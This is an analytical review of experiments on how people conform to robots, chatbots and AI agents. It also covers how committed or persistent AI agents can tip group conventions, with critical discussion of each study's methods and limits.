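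People have played a similar game. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs tried to give the same name to a picture of a face, earning money if they matched and losing it if they didn't. Once everyone in a group used the same name, the experimenters added confederates who pushed a new one.

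The largest minority that failed made up 21 per cent of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25 per cent. When the minority was below 25 per cent, an average of only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name at the end. When it was 25 to 27 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent of them were. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not a universal figure, and five successes and five failures are too few to estimate it very precisely.

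*Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes these confederates as computer bots. If that is right, machines have already overturned a convention among people. But the players saw only the names that they and their partners had typed, so the result doesn't show how people treat a partner they know is a machine. It also doesn't show that the players changed their beliefs. They lost money whenever they failed to match, which gave them a reason to switch names even if they believed nothing new about the face.

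Since 2024, researchers have also run the game with language models playing every part. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested groups of 24 or 48 agents, each group built on a single model. The committed share needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which name was already established. As they played, the agents came to favour some names, even when they had shown no preference at the start. A minority that never moves has far more influence when it pushes towards a convention the others already favour. In a population built on a DeepSeek model, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found that 3 per cent could move everyone from one convention to another, but moving them back took more than 63 per cent.

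The influence of committed agents also depends on their position in the network. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents whose responses came from four language models. On a network where a few agents had many more connections than the rest, the median share of committed agents needed was 3 per cent if they had the most connections, 16 per cent if they were placed at random, and 35 per cent if they had the fewest. A moderator that replies to everyone in the history group has about as many connections as a member can have, so counting it as just one member among two hundred would understate its influence.

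Stubbornness helps a minority only if its members agree. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), groups of language models were less likely to reach agreement the more stubborn moves their members made (correlation −0.44). Ten copies of one model that all prefer "1920s" could act as a committed minority, whereas ten stubborn people with different preferences would mostly block one another. Agreement among copies could therefore matter more here than each copy's consistency. The committed members in Xie's model and in the language-model populations gave the same name every time, so these studies do not show whether a minority that sometimes gave another name would need to be larger.

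Results from language models may also be a poor guide to people. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight fairly small models changed their stated confidence in a claim after hearing from another agent, over 73,080 exchanges. The models often broke the averaging rule, sometimes moving away from the other agent's position or past it. In simulations based on these measurements, populations built from four of the eight models drifted into confident belief in false claims, whatever the shape of the network. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls social simulation with language models "an emerging but still unreliable methodology".

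### When people stop listening

The averaging model assumes that w stays the same however the agent behaves. In practice, people may get tired of a member who never concedes and give it less weight. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* discusses a related possibility, that ordinary people become more stubborn over time, which would also reduce w.

A single drop in w makes little difference if nothing else influences the members. If w falls from 0.05 to 0.04 and stays there, they take 17 rounds instead of 14 to cover half the distance to the agent's position, and they still end up there. If w keeps falling, they can stop partway. The table shows how far the members finally move in each case, starting from w = 0.05.

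| The agent | The weight members give it | Share of the gap they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Never moves | Stays the same | 100% |
| Moves 1% of the gap each round | Stays the same | 83% |
| Never moves | Falls by 5% each round | 64% |
| Moves 5% of the gap each round | Stays the same | 50% |
| Never moves | Falls by 10% each round | 40% |
| Never moves | Halves each round | 10% |

An agent that concedes a little and keeps the members' attention can therefore have more influence than one that concedes nothing and slowly loses it. The members reach an immovable agent's position only if the weights they give it, added up over all future rounds, grow without limit. Even then, they may move too slowly for it to matter in practice. If the weight w is 0.05 in the first round, half that in the second, a third in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit, but the members need more than half a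 million rounds to cover half the gap.

In *Reciprocity of social influence*, Mahmoodi, Bahrami and Mehring (2018) tested whether people give less weight to someone who ignores them. Participants estimated where a dot had appeared on a screen, saw a partner's estimate, and then either revised their own or watched the partner revise. The partner was really an algorithm. Its first estimates were equally accurate throughout, but it moved a lot towards the participant's estimates in some parts of the experiment and very little in others. Participants moved further towards the partner's estimates when the partner moved more towards theirs. When a partner presented as human changed its behaviour partway through, the difference was about 5 to 8 percentage points of the gap between the two estimates, compared with an average shift of 34 per cent of that gap.

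That drop is modest and may not be a penalty. The first experiment did not detect less influence for the unyielding partner than for one whose revisions participants never saw, so people may have been rewarding partners who listened rather than punishing those who didn't. The experiment also doesn't show the weight falling further round after round, which would be needed to stop the members partway.

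When Mahmoodi and colleagues told other participants that the partner was a computer, the effect disappeared. Most of these participants showed a slight effect in the opposite direction, and on average they moved further towards the computer (42 per cent of the gap) than others had towards the supposed human. Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence*, got a similar result when people judged lengths. A computer that hardly moved towards participants' estimates had no less influence on them than one that moved a lot. Zonca and colleagues also tested a humanoid robot, and participants lost confidence in its competence when it yielded to them.

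So the assumption that w stays constant may be safer for a machine than for a person, at least when people don't expect the machine to listen. That gives an immovable AI agent an advantage unrelated to its steadiness. But the partners in both studies gave fairly accurate estimates of things that nobody had strong feelings about. If the software has just rejected a history group member's appeal for the third time, that member has more reason to stop listening to it.

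## Experiments comparing pressure from AI with pressure from people

In the dot experiments by Mahmoodi and colleagues, people shifted their answers more towards those of a partner they believed to be a computer than towards those of one they believed to be human. But each participant had only one partner and no reason to care about its approval. Asch's subjects faced a group, and in the 2010s researchers began replacing that group with machines.

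### From silent robots to robots that argue

The first experiments mostly found no conformity to robots. *Humans Conform to Robots* (Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018) describes two teams that seated adults among robots which all gave the same wrong answer to Asch's line task. Neither team found that the adults conformed to the robots, although one did find conformity when human actors gave the wrong answers. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) reports that children aged seven to nine, unlike adults, went along with a group of robots.

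Salomons and colleagues suspected that the line task kept people from conforming to robots, because adults can see for themselves which line is longer. They had 30 people play a card game with three toy robots, each 15 centimetres tall. In each round, the players were given a word such as "irony" and chose which of six pictures fitted it best. In six of the 20 rounds, all three robots chose a reasonable picture that differed from the participant's, and the participant could then switch. People who saw the robots' choices switched in 29 per cent of these rounds, compared with 6 per cent for people who did not see them.

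When asked why they had switched, nobody mentioned peer pressure. Most said that the robots seemed clever or that a majority was probably right. After a switch that was a mistake, participants followed the robots in the next such round only 29 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent after a successful switch. That looks like informational influence, since people used the robots' answers as evidence and relied on them less after they proved wrong.

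Hertz and Wiese reported in 2018 that people conformed equally to humans, robots and computers on analytical tasks, but more to humans on social ones. In *Social influences in the digital era* (2022), Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini showed 156 people a cloud of white dots for seven seconds, then gave them two estimates of the number of dots, one from an AI and one from a person. One estimate was 15 per cent too high and the other 15 per cent too low. Participants' own answers were slightly closer to the AI's. When 102 other people judged which of two words better described a dreamlike picture, their answers were slightly closer to the person's choice. Riva and colleagues warned that these results might not last as AI improved.

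Newer machines can also argue for their answers. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026), 22 secondary-school students worked through a geometry problem with a robot. All the students produced evidence for the correct solution, but the robot proposed a wrong one and defended it. Three students sided with the robot at once, eleven more did so after a debate, and eight never did. No human partner made the same argument to other students for comparison, so a classmate might have persuaded just as many. Still, the contrast with the line experiments suggests that their results do not predict well how people respond to machines that can give reasons.

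### Human and AI doctors of equal accuracy

Comparing human and AI influence fairly is difficult if participants think one source knows more. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by telling participants exactly how accurate each source was. Sixty Americans without a background in computer science imagined they were assistant physicians. In each of 52 scenarios, a patient had either appendicitis or sigmoid diverticulitis, a disease of the lower bowel. A nurse reported one symptom, and the patient's record showed diagnoses from one to three clinicians, each labelled human or AI.

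The symptom indicated the right disease 66.7 per cent of the time. Each clinician was right equally often, supposedly using independent information. Participants chose a disease and stated their confidence. They earned a small bonus for each correct diagnosis and another if their confidence was close to the true probability.

With these figures, Bayes' theorem gives the correct level of confidence for every scenario. A source that is right two times out of three doubles the odds of the disease it points to. If the symptom and a human clinician point to appendicitis and an AI points to diverticulitis, the human and the AI cancel out, leaving odds of 2 to 1 for appendicitis, or 67 per cent. If one disease has two more pieces of evidence than the other, the correct confidence in it is 80 per cent, and with three more it is 89 per cent.

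Zhong and colleagues then estimated how much weight people actually gave each source:

log odds of appendicitis = bias + (a × symptom) + (b × human advice) + (c × AI advice)

Each piece of evidence counts as ln 2, or about 0.69, positive if it points to appendicitis and negative if it points to diverticulitis. The bias is any general leaning towards one disease. A weight of 1 means that people used the evidence exactly in line with Bayes' theorem, and a weight of 0 means that they ignored it.

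On average, participants gave the symptom a weight of 1.41, human advice 1.00 and AI advice 0.87. The difference between human and AI advice was statistically significant but small. Leaving the bias aside, a single human diagnosis would raise a person's confidence from 50 to 67 per cent, and a single AI diagnosis to 65 per cent.

Zhong and colleagues use the model to separate informational from normative influence. They count people's response to the accuracy of the evidence as informational influence, and any extra weight people give one source over an equally accurate one as normative influence. As the evidence for a disease grew stronger, participants became more confident in that diagnosis, at about the same rate with AI advisers as with human ones. Zhong and colleagues concluded that AI and human advisers had comparable informational influence, though they acknowledge that their test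 could only rule out a large difference.

The researchers looked for normative influence in scenarios where either humans or AIs supported the diagnosis that the symptom suggested. The table shows how often participants chose that diagnosis.

| Correct probability of the diagnosis | Humans supported it | AIs supported it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 57% |
| 67% | 87% | 81% |
| 80% | 91% | 85% |
| 89% | 89% | 89% |

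The gap was widest when the evidence was evenly balanced. In those scenarios, the symptom and one human pointed to one diagnosis and two AIs to the other, or the symptom and one AI pointed to one and two humans to the other. The estimated weights predict average confidence in the symptom's diagnosis of 61 per cent when a human supported it and 55 per cent when an AI did. Participants reported 59 and 54 per cent, so the model describes their behaviour well, though it may not correctly explain it.

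### Does extra weight mean social pressure?

Normative influence, as Deutsch and Gerard defined it, depends on other people's expectations. The clinicians in this experiment existed only in a fictional record, so they would never learn what the participant decided, and the bonuses rewarded only accuracy. Zhong and colleagues reply that people can internalise social influence, so that it works even when nobody is watching. That may be true, but a difference in weights doesn't show that it happened here.

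The weights also fit this interpretation poorly. People gave human advice a weight of 1.00, exactly what its accuracy justified. It had extra weight only in comparison with AI advice, which people underused. The source they overweighted was the symptom, abdominal pain, which cannot exert social pressure.

A simpler explanation is that participants did not fully believe what the instructions said about the AI. They may have doubted that it was right 66.7 per cent of the time, or assumed that several AI clinicians were really one system repeating itself. In either case, they would have given AI advice less weight because they thought it was weaker evidence, which is an informational reason. Zhong and colleagues mention both possibilities.

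The measures of informational and normative influence also overlap. If people give AI advice less weight, their confidence should rise more slowly as that advice accumulates, and the test of informational influence looked for this slower rise. The finding that AI had as much informational influence as people but less normative influence may therefore reflect a single small difference that only the more sensitive analysis detected.

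In the second experiment, the human advantage disappeared. Fifty participants judged 72 scenarios in which either three human advisers disagreed with one AI adviser or three AI advisers disagreed with one human. Each scenario included a bar chart of every source's accuracy, which ranged from about 55 to 99 per cent. Participants gave human and AI advice the same weight, 0.30, and gave the symptom a weight of 0.72. They followed the majority about 75 per cent of the time when it was more accurate than the lone dissenter, and just under a third of the time when it was less accurate. Whether the majority was human or AI made almost no difference.

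Participants gave all the evidence much less weight than in the first experiment. In one scenario, three AIs with 65 per cent accuracy diagnosed diverticulitis, while a human and a symptom, each with 55 per cent accuracy, pointed to appendicitis. The correct probability of diverticulitis was 81 per cent. Participants' confidence in it would be only about 59 per cent, based on the weights they used and leaving out their slight leaning towards appendicitis.

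The second result fits the idea that people had doubted the AI's accuracy, since a chart in every scenario would make it harder to doubt. Zhong and colleagues suggest instead that the charts drew attention away from who was speaking, or that the harder task left people less able to favour humans. The preference may also have survived but been too small to detect. If people still discounted AI advice by 13 per cent, weights of this size would differ by only 0.04.

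A better test would vary whether the advisers see the participant's answer, as Deutsch and Gerard did by seating people either face to face or behind partitions. If participants gave human advice more weight when the clinician could see their answers, but did not give AI advice more weight when the AI could see them, that would be much stronger evidence of a difference in normative influence.

### Well-known chatbots and unknown people

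Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026) found in *Conforming to AI vs. humans* that people conformed more to AI than to other people. They recruited 354 adults in South Korea between November 2025 and January 2026. Participants made eight judgements, such as how many blue shapes were in an image, how long a person's arm was or how fast-paced an artwork seemed. After each judgement, they saw four similar opinions, rated how credible each was and answered again. Some participants saw the opinions next to common Korean names and person icons, while others saw the same opinions next to the names and logos of well-known AI services.

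Lee and colleagues measured how much closer each participant moved to the average of the four opinions:

conformity = (distance before − distance after) / (distance before + distance after)

If a participant first answers 3 on a ten-point scale, sees opinions that average 7.2 and changes to 5, their distance from that average falls from 4.2 to 2.2. The score is 2.0/(4.2 + 2.2), or 0.31. Scores were about 0.05 lower on average when the opinions carried human names. For this participant, that would mean moving to about 4.75 instead of 5. The effect was statistically significant but no larger in practical terms than the opposite effect Zhong and colleagues had found.

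The most likely reason the results clash is that Zhong and colleagues told people how accurate each source was, while Lee and colleagues let them guess. People who assume that an AI is good at counting have a reason to follow it. In Lee and colleagues' study, separate comparisons showed a significant AI advantage only when participants counted shapes, although the advantage did not differ reliably between objective and subjective tasks overall. Riva and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because 121 of the 156 people in their dot experiment thought the AI was more accurate than the human. If the instructions say that both are right equally often, the AI should lose this advantage, and any doubts about letting a machine make a diagnosis could lead participants to follow people more.

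In the Korean study, the AI advantage remained after Lee and colleagues adjusted for how credible participants had found the opinions, which does not fit this explanation so well. A single rating might not capture everything people believe about an AI's abilities, and the logos may have caught participants' attention. The comparison was also uneven, since participants probably knew the AI services by reputation but knew only the people's names. A friend or a recognised expert might have had more influence than either the AI services or these strangers.

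The difference in results probably isn't due to whether participants saw the human and AI sources together. Zhong and colleagues showed human and AI advisers side by side, which might have encouraged people to take sides, while Lee and colleagues showed each participant only one kind. But Riva and colleagues also showed both together, and the AI still had more influence in the dot task. Nationality could matter, and so could the task (diagnosing a patient or counting shapes), but nobody has yet run both tasks on the same people.

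Lee and colleagues also asked participants how often other people ignored or excluded them. Those who reported more exclusion conformed less to the AI opinions, but exclusion was unrelated to how much they conformed to the human ones. The results for loneliness followed the same pattern. Lee and colleagues suggest that excluded people respond to chances to reconnect with others, which an AI does not offer.

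If so, excluded people should have conformed more to the human opinions, but they did not. Lee and colleagues reply that a name and an icon on a screen may not have offered much chance of connection either. That is plausible, but it makes the lower conformity to AI harder to explain. People who feel excluded might use chatbots less, or trust unfamiliar sources less. The study measured exclusion instead of creating it, so it can't separate these possibilities. Lee and colleagues also say their design cannot distinguish conformity from taking advice.

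### One agent, three agents or five

Neither of these studies let people talk to the machines, but *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025) had 94 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games in a text chat with one, three or five AI agents. The instructions identified the agents as AI. The agents had cartoon faces, and they supported the participant's view on one topic and opposed it on the other. All participants saw the same arguments in the same order, so only the number of agents presenting them differed.

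When one agent disagreed with participants, they moved an average of 0.16 points away from its position on a six-point scale. When three agents disagreed, participants moved 0.51 points towards the agents' position. Five agents did not produce a reliably larger shift than one. When the agents agreed with participants, five agents made participants' opinions more extreme than three did (a shift of 0.58 points compared with 0.13), but neither shift differed reliably from the shift with one agent.

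Participants also rated how much they felt they had to agree. When the agents disagreed with them, the average rating on a seven-point scale was 2.94 with one agent, 3.85 with three and 3.75 with five. Even the two higher averages were just below the middle of the scale. In written answers, one person in the single-agent group mentioned pressure, as did four in the three-agent group and six in the five-agent group. One participant compared the agents to a high school clique.

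Some of this pressure may have come from the host, another agent that introduced each topic and asked for opinions. Two participants recalled the host pointing out that the other agents all agreed, which it could not say about a single agent. If a facilitator in the history group announced that three members agreed about a photograph, the announcement might make the person who disagreed feel more isolated than the disagreement alone would. Song and colleagues did not test three agents without the host's comments, so it is hard to separate the effect of those comments from the effect of the agents' agreement.

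Song and colleagues suggest that five agents changed opinions less than three because of reactance, meaning that people push back when they feel their freedom is threatened. But participants did not report more pressure from five agents than from three, and the study did not measure reactance directly. The five-agent group was also about seven years younger on average than the other two groups. Younger participants in that group reported more pressure, so age may have inflated the group's pressure score. Each group had only about 30 people, so the difference between three and five agents may be partly due to chance.

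Song and colleagues found no sign that more agents increased informational influence. They suggest that when several agents made the same point, people saw it as repetition from one system. However, one of their questions asked whether the agents' opinion had influenced the participant's decision, and someone who had given in to pressure could also have said yes.

The results look different when questions have right answers. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people predicted things such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or would want to see a speed-dating partner again. They answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was right 70 per cent of the time. People did not rely steadily more on the advice as panels grew, but they relied on it more when the panel agreed. When three AIs agreed on someone's income, participants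 who had disagreed switched 84 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent when the panel was split. For dating, the figures were 63 and 35 per cent.

Unanimous panels also led people to abandon correct answers. On the income questions, participants who were right kept their answer 21 per cent of the time when all three AIs were wrong, compared with 60 per cent when two of the three were wrong. With five AIs, a single dissenter reduced switching on some tasks. However, Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign unanimity at random. The AIs were more likely to agree when a person's profile clearly suggested one answer, so participants may have changed their minds partly because the profile looked more convincing the second time.

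These participants reported little pressure, with average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, even when they changed many of their answers. Some described feeling pushed, but one explained that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". Several AIs can seemingly serve as extra evidence when people are trying to get an answer right, and feel more like a clique when people are discussing their opinions. Neither study had a group of human advisers or discussion partners for comparison, so neither shows whether people would have felt more pressure from other people.

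### Moral judgements in front of people and avatars

*Moral conformity in a digital world* (Bocian, Gonidis and Everett, 2024) came closer to Asch's original set-up. In the first experiment, 103 students in Poland read 20 short descriptions of mildly bad behaviour, such as a woman spanking her child with a spatula or a man talking loudly on the phone in a cinema. They judged privately whether each person was mainly good or mainly bad. About two weeks later, they repeated the judgements aloud in a room with three confederates, who always gave the opposite of the participant's earlier answer. Participants changed their judgements 43 per cent of the time.

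In the second experiment, 138 students in Britain made the same judgements in virtual reality. Three avatars sat at a table, and their answers appeared as text on a whiteboard before the student answered. The experimenters told some students that other people controlled the avatars and told the rest that AI did. Students who thought people controlled the avatars changed their judgements 30 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for those who thought AI did.

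The four-point difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from nine points less conformity to AI to one point more. The avatars behaved the same way under both labels, so the experiment isolates the effect of the label, but it isn't precise enough to show that the label has no effect.

The lower rates in virtual reality are harder to interpret. Bocian and colleagues argue that people in the room have a stronger social presence than avatars. But the experiments also took place in different countries, and participants spoke their answers in one and pressed a button in the other. The drop from 43 to 30 per cent may therefore have several causes, none of them related to AI.

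There was also no control group of people who answered twice without pressure. Bocian and colleagues defend this by citing earlier work in which moral judgements made about a week apart had correlations of around 0.6 to 0.7. But if answers to a good-or-bad question split evenly and have a correlation of that size, 15 to 20 per cent of them will change without any pressure. Ordinary changes of mind could therefore account for half or more of the changes in virtual reality.

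This also affects the comparison between humans and AI. The raw figures are close, with 30 per cent of answers changing with human-controlled avatars and 26 per cent with AI-controlled ones. But if 17 per cent would have changed anyway, pressure would explain 13 points of the first figure and 9 of the second, so AI pressure would be about a third weaker. A control group would show how much of the change was due to pressure, and a larger sample would show whether the difference between the human and AI labels is real.

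Even then, it would be unclear why people agreed with the group. Bocian and colleagues chose behaviour that people found neither clearly acceptable nor clearly terrible. When three others call someone a bad person, a participant may want to avoid standing out or may think the others have noticed something important. Asking participants for a final private judgement after the group had left would help distinguish public compliance from a real change of mind.

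### The same behaviour under different labels

The experiments that compare humans with AI keep the behaviour of the two the same. Bocian and colleagues' avatars opposed the participant on every judgement, whether a human or an AI supposedly controlled them, and Lee and colleagues showed identical opinions under human and AI names. This is the right way to isolate the effect of the label, but it means neither source is more consistent than the other. The experiments on group size have a similar limit. Song and colleagues' agents held their position whether there were one, three or five of them. Tsuchiya and Baba's panels varied in how much the AIs agreed with one another on a case, which is different from one AI treating similar cases alike over time.

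In the history group, the equivalent would be to have the volunteer and the software remove exactly the same posts, then add more copies of the software. Judging by these experiments, the label alone might make members slightly more or less likely to go along, depending partly on how competent they think the software is. But the experiments don't indicate what would happen if either moderator started letting some posts about parking through. They help estimate how strong the pressure from AI is, but they can't show whether the AI's consistency causes it.

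## Experiments that vary how steady the machine is

In a few experiments, researchers varied how steady the machine was by adding random moves to simple bots, telling AI agents to stick to their wording, or having an agent give way halfway through a discussion. None of the experiments included people who behaved in the same steady or unsteady ways. They can therefore show how a steadier machine affects a group, but not whether a steady person would have the same effect.

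### Bots that sometimes move at random

Shirado and Christakis (2017) ran the simplest of these tests in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*. They recruited 4,000 people online and ran 230 sessions, each on a network with 20 positions. Each player chose green, orange or purple, could change colour at any time, and saw only the colours of directly connected players. A group succeeded once no two connected players had the same colour. Its members earned more the sooner this happened, and got no bonus if it took longer than five minutes.

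A group can easily get stuck in this game. Every player may already have the best colour available, given their neighbours' colours, and still one clash remains that no single change can fix. Someone then has to make a move that looks wrong and creates a new clash before the group can find a solution.

In 180 of the sessions, three bots replaced three of the people. Each bot chose the colour least common among its neighbours. Some bots always did this, while others picked a colour at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time. Shirado and Christakis put the bots in the best-connected positions, the least-connected ones or random ones. In another 20 sessions, three of the best-connected positions each kept one colour throughout, taken from a known solution to the network.

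This design separates steadiness from immovability, two kinds of consistency that Moscovici's confederates combined. A bot that always follows the rule is perfectly steady, but it still changes colour in response to its neighbours. An immovable position never changes colour. The table shows the results for the best-connected positions.

| What filled the three best-connected positions | Groups that finished | Median time (seconds) |
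|---|---|---|
| People | 20 of 30 | 232.4 |
| Bots with no random moves | 12 of 20 | 170.6 |
| Bots with 10% random moves | 17 of 20 | 103.1 |
| Bots with 30% random moves | 10 of 20 | 298.1 |
| Fixed, correct colours | 18 of 20 | 133.1 |

Of the nine combinations of randomness and position, only one did significantly better than people alone: central bots that moved at random 10 per cent of the time. One significant result in nine could be chance, but the advantage held when Shirado and Christakis adjusted for the number of possible solutions, which made some networks much easier than others. Times still varied a lot. When bots in the least-connected positions moved at random 30 per cent of the time, the median was lower, at 70.6 seconds, but six of the 20 groups never finished.

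The bots also changed how people played. In groups without bots, players took about 4 per cent of their opportunities to make a move that added clashes. Central bots with no random moves lowered that rate, and people then spent longer in clashes that nobody could fix alone. Bots with 10 per cent random moves made the best-connected people play more randomly and those at the edge less randomly. When bots made 30 per cent of their moves at random, even people at the edge played more randomly.

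So the bots' steadiness spread to the people around them. Players did best by differing from their neighbours, so this isn't conformity in Asch's sense, and some of the effect may not be social. When neighbours rarely change colour, a player has less reason to try something else, and a sensible move is less likely to fail because a neighbour moved at the same moment. Still, this is the clearest sign so far that a steady machine can make people steadier even when they can influence it.

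Players were less satisfied with their neighbours when the bots were more random, although a little randomness helped the group most. They couldn't see the whole network, so they couldn't tell that the most orderly neighbours were helping to keep them stuck. The steady bots didn't make groups slower than people alone, but they helped less than slightly random ones.

The fixed colours did about as well as the bots with 10 per cent random moves, but only because the colours were right. When simulations gave those three positions random colours, 62 per cent of the networks had no solution. An unchanging choice in a central position therefore helps a group if it is correct, but can otherwise make success impossible.

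Shirado and Christakis had not told players about the bots. In an extra experiment with 340 people, they labelled the bots, which made random moves 10 per cent of the time. Groups typically took about 153 seconds, compared with 103 when the bots were unlabelled, but the difference was not statistically significant. The label didn't cancel the bots' effect on how people played, though 20 sessions are too few to rule out a real slowdown.

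### People and AI agents describing one shape

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, used language models in a game that rewarded agreement. Each group had 24 members, who all saw the same tangram, an abstract figure built from seven flat pieces, for 40 rounds. In each round, members met in random pairs. Each partner wrote one English sentence about the figure, then saw the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. People earned more money for higher scores. The people knew that AI agents might be taking part, but not how many.

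Chen and colleagues used software that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. They compared the lists to score how similar two sentences were, with identical sentences scoring 1. A group's consensus was the average similarity between all pairs of members' sentences in the final round.

| AI agents | People | Consensus | Pairs that mix a person and an AI |
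|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 24 | 0.70 | 0% |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.75 | 23% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.53 | 46% |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.59 | 52% |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.73 | 39% |

Chen and colleagues divide these results into three regimes. Consensus was 8.0 per cent stronger with 12.5 per cent AI than among people alone. It was 23.1 per cent weaker with 33.3 per cent AI and 14.5 per cent weaker with 50 per cent, but recovered with 75 per cent. In the group with three agents, the agents seemed to move towards people's descriptions more than people moved towards theirs, though three agents were too few to be sure. In the groups with eight or more, people moved significantly further towards the agents' starting descriptions than the agents moved towards people's.

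The dip in consensus in the middle may partly reflect the number of mixed pairs. Before anyone had interacted, the agents' sentences were already much more alike than the people's. If people and agents had kept to their own styles, consensus would be weakest where mixed pairs are most common. It would partly recover at 75 per cent because most members were then running on one model. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiments, pairs of people and pairs of AI systems developed shared descriptions, but pairs of one person and one AI consistently failed to. The number of mixed pairs can't fully explain the results, though, because consensus was weaker with eight agents than with twelve, and people did move towards the agents.

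The groups with three and 18 agents agreed to about the same degree, but on very different descriptions. The lasting vocabulary included "rabbit" and "sit" with three agents, but was mostly words such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" with 18. Chen and colleagues had another language model rate how far each description likened the figure to something real, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.80 with three agents to 0.05 with 18.

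Chen and colleagues also traced where the final words came from. They took the words that appeared in all of the last five rounds and compared how often agents and people had used each one in the first three rounds it was in use, adjusting for the number of agents and people. A score of 50 per cent means that agents and people contributed in proportion to their numbers. In the group with 33.3 per cent AI, the agents scored 60.7 per cent, which means that each agent used a lasting word early on about one and a half times as often as each person did. Chen and colleagues describe 60.7 per cent as the share of the final words that agents contributed, but if every word had the average score, the agents would account for about 44 per cent of the early uses.

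That is still more than their share, but individual agents were not unusually persuasive. When Chen and colleagues estimated how strongly each member drew others towards their wording, the scores for agents and people did not differ significantly in any group. The agents' combined influence seems to come from uniformity across copies. A person who met three agents in a row heard nearly the same description three times, while three people would probably have given three different ones.

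The main weakness is that each percentage in the table comes from a single group, whose members influence one another. If one person in the group with eight agents had come up with a catchy comparison in the second round, that group's consensus might have been much stronger. The significance tests can't separate the effect of the agents from such accidents, so the three regimes need repeating with many groups before anyone relies on the percentages. The players were also recruited from universities in China and wrote in English, so some may have borrowed the agents' wording because it was fluent.

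### Agents that persist and agents that adapt

Chen and colleagues then asked how much the agents' behaviour mattered. They used two measures, both built from the similarity scores:

adoption = similarity(own new sentence, partner's sentence) − similarity(own previous sentence, partner's sentence)

persistence = similarity(own new sentence, own previous sentence)

If a player's previous sentence had a similarity of 0.50 with the partner's and the new one has a similarity of 0.65, adoption is 0.15. A player who repeats a sentence word for word has a persistence of 1. In the adoption formula as Chen and colleagues write it, the partner's sentence comes from the same round as the player's new one, so the player has not yet seen it. Adoption would then measure how far the player moved towards what others in the group were saying, not how much the player copied one partner.

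Both people and agents adopted more in the first 20 rounds and persisted more in the last 20, but people changed more. Their persistence rose by 0.143, compared with 0.059 for the agents. Chen and colleagues think the agents' stability gave the group a fixed region to settle in. This stability may not be typical of language models. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) reports that groups of language models kept switching and overreacted to feedback in another coordination game.

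To test whether persistence matters, Chen and colleagues ran two more groups of eight agents and 16 people, changing only the agents' instructions. In one, they told the agents to strongly prefer keeping their wording stable and to avoid a partner's expressions that didn't fit their own interpretation. In the other, they told the agents to reuse or imitate their partner's phrasing.

For these groups, Chen and colleagues compared the agents' influence on wording with their influence on ideas. They sorted all the descriptions into clusters by meaning and scored the agents' contribution to the lasting clusters, as they had for words. The conceptual-lexical ratio is the cluster score divided by the word score. A ratio above 1 means the agents shaped the group's ideas more than its vocabulary.

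| Instructions to the agents | Change in consensus | Conceptual-lexical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None about style | – | 0.599 |
| Persist | 9.6% weaker | 1.304 (117.8% higher) |
| Adopt | No significant change | 0.342 (42.8% lower) |

The averaging model predicts this trade-off for persistent agents, which slow agreement but move it closer to their own position. Each person in these groups met an agent in only about 14 of the 40 rounds, so a longer game might have ended in more agreement, closer to the agents' position. The model also implies that adaptive agents should have strengthened consensus, but they did not reliably do so.

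The ratio is an awkward measure of influence because it can rise either when agents shape more of the group's ideas or when people pick up fewer of the agents' words. It more than doubled with persistent agents. If the score for words had stayed at 60.7 per cent, the score for ideas would have risen from about 36 to 79 per cent. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that rigid agents dominated the group's ideas is plausible, but the ratio alone can't establish it.

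The instruction to persist also mixed steadiness with resistance to influence. Everyone described the same figure in every round, so an agent could treat like cases alike only by repeating itself, which kept it from adopting anyone else's description. Similarly, if the history group tested a moderator with only one photograph, nobody could tell whether it labels all similar photographs the same way or just refuses to change its label for this one.

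In a test more relevant to steadiness, Chen and colleagues replaced the agents' Qwen model with a smaller one from the same family, again with eight agents and 16 people. Consensus rose from 0.53 to 0.73, slightly above the level among people alone, and the conceptual-lexical ratio fell by 22.9 per cent. Their explanation is that the smaller model couldn't keep its descriptions consistent from round to round, so people had nothing stable to move towards and converged among themselves instead.

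That may be right, but a smaller model is worse at many things. It may have had less influence because it described the figure badly, made less use of the similarity scores, or produced agents that were less alike from the start. Adding random variation to the larger model's wording, as Shirado and Christakis did with their bots' colours, would test steadiness without changing ability. The result also means that the three regimes depend on the model, since consensus did not suffer here when a third of the group was AI.

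People's answers to a questionnaire afterwards suggest that much of the agreement was public compliance. People in the group with 75 per cent AI agreed least with their group's final description, although its consensus was among the strongest. That group had only six people and 18 agents. The agents were writing about triangles and squares, and pay depended on matching, so the people had good reason to write about triangles too, whatever they thought of the description.

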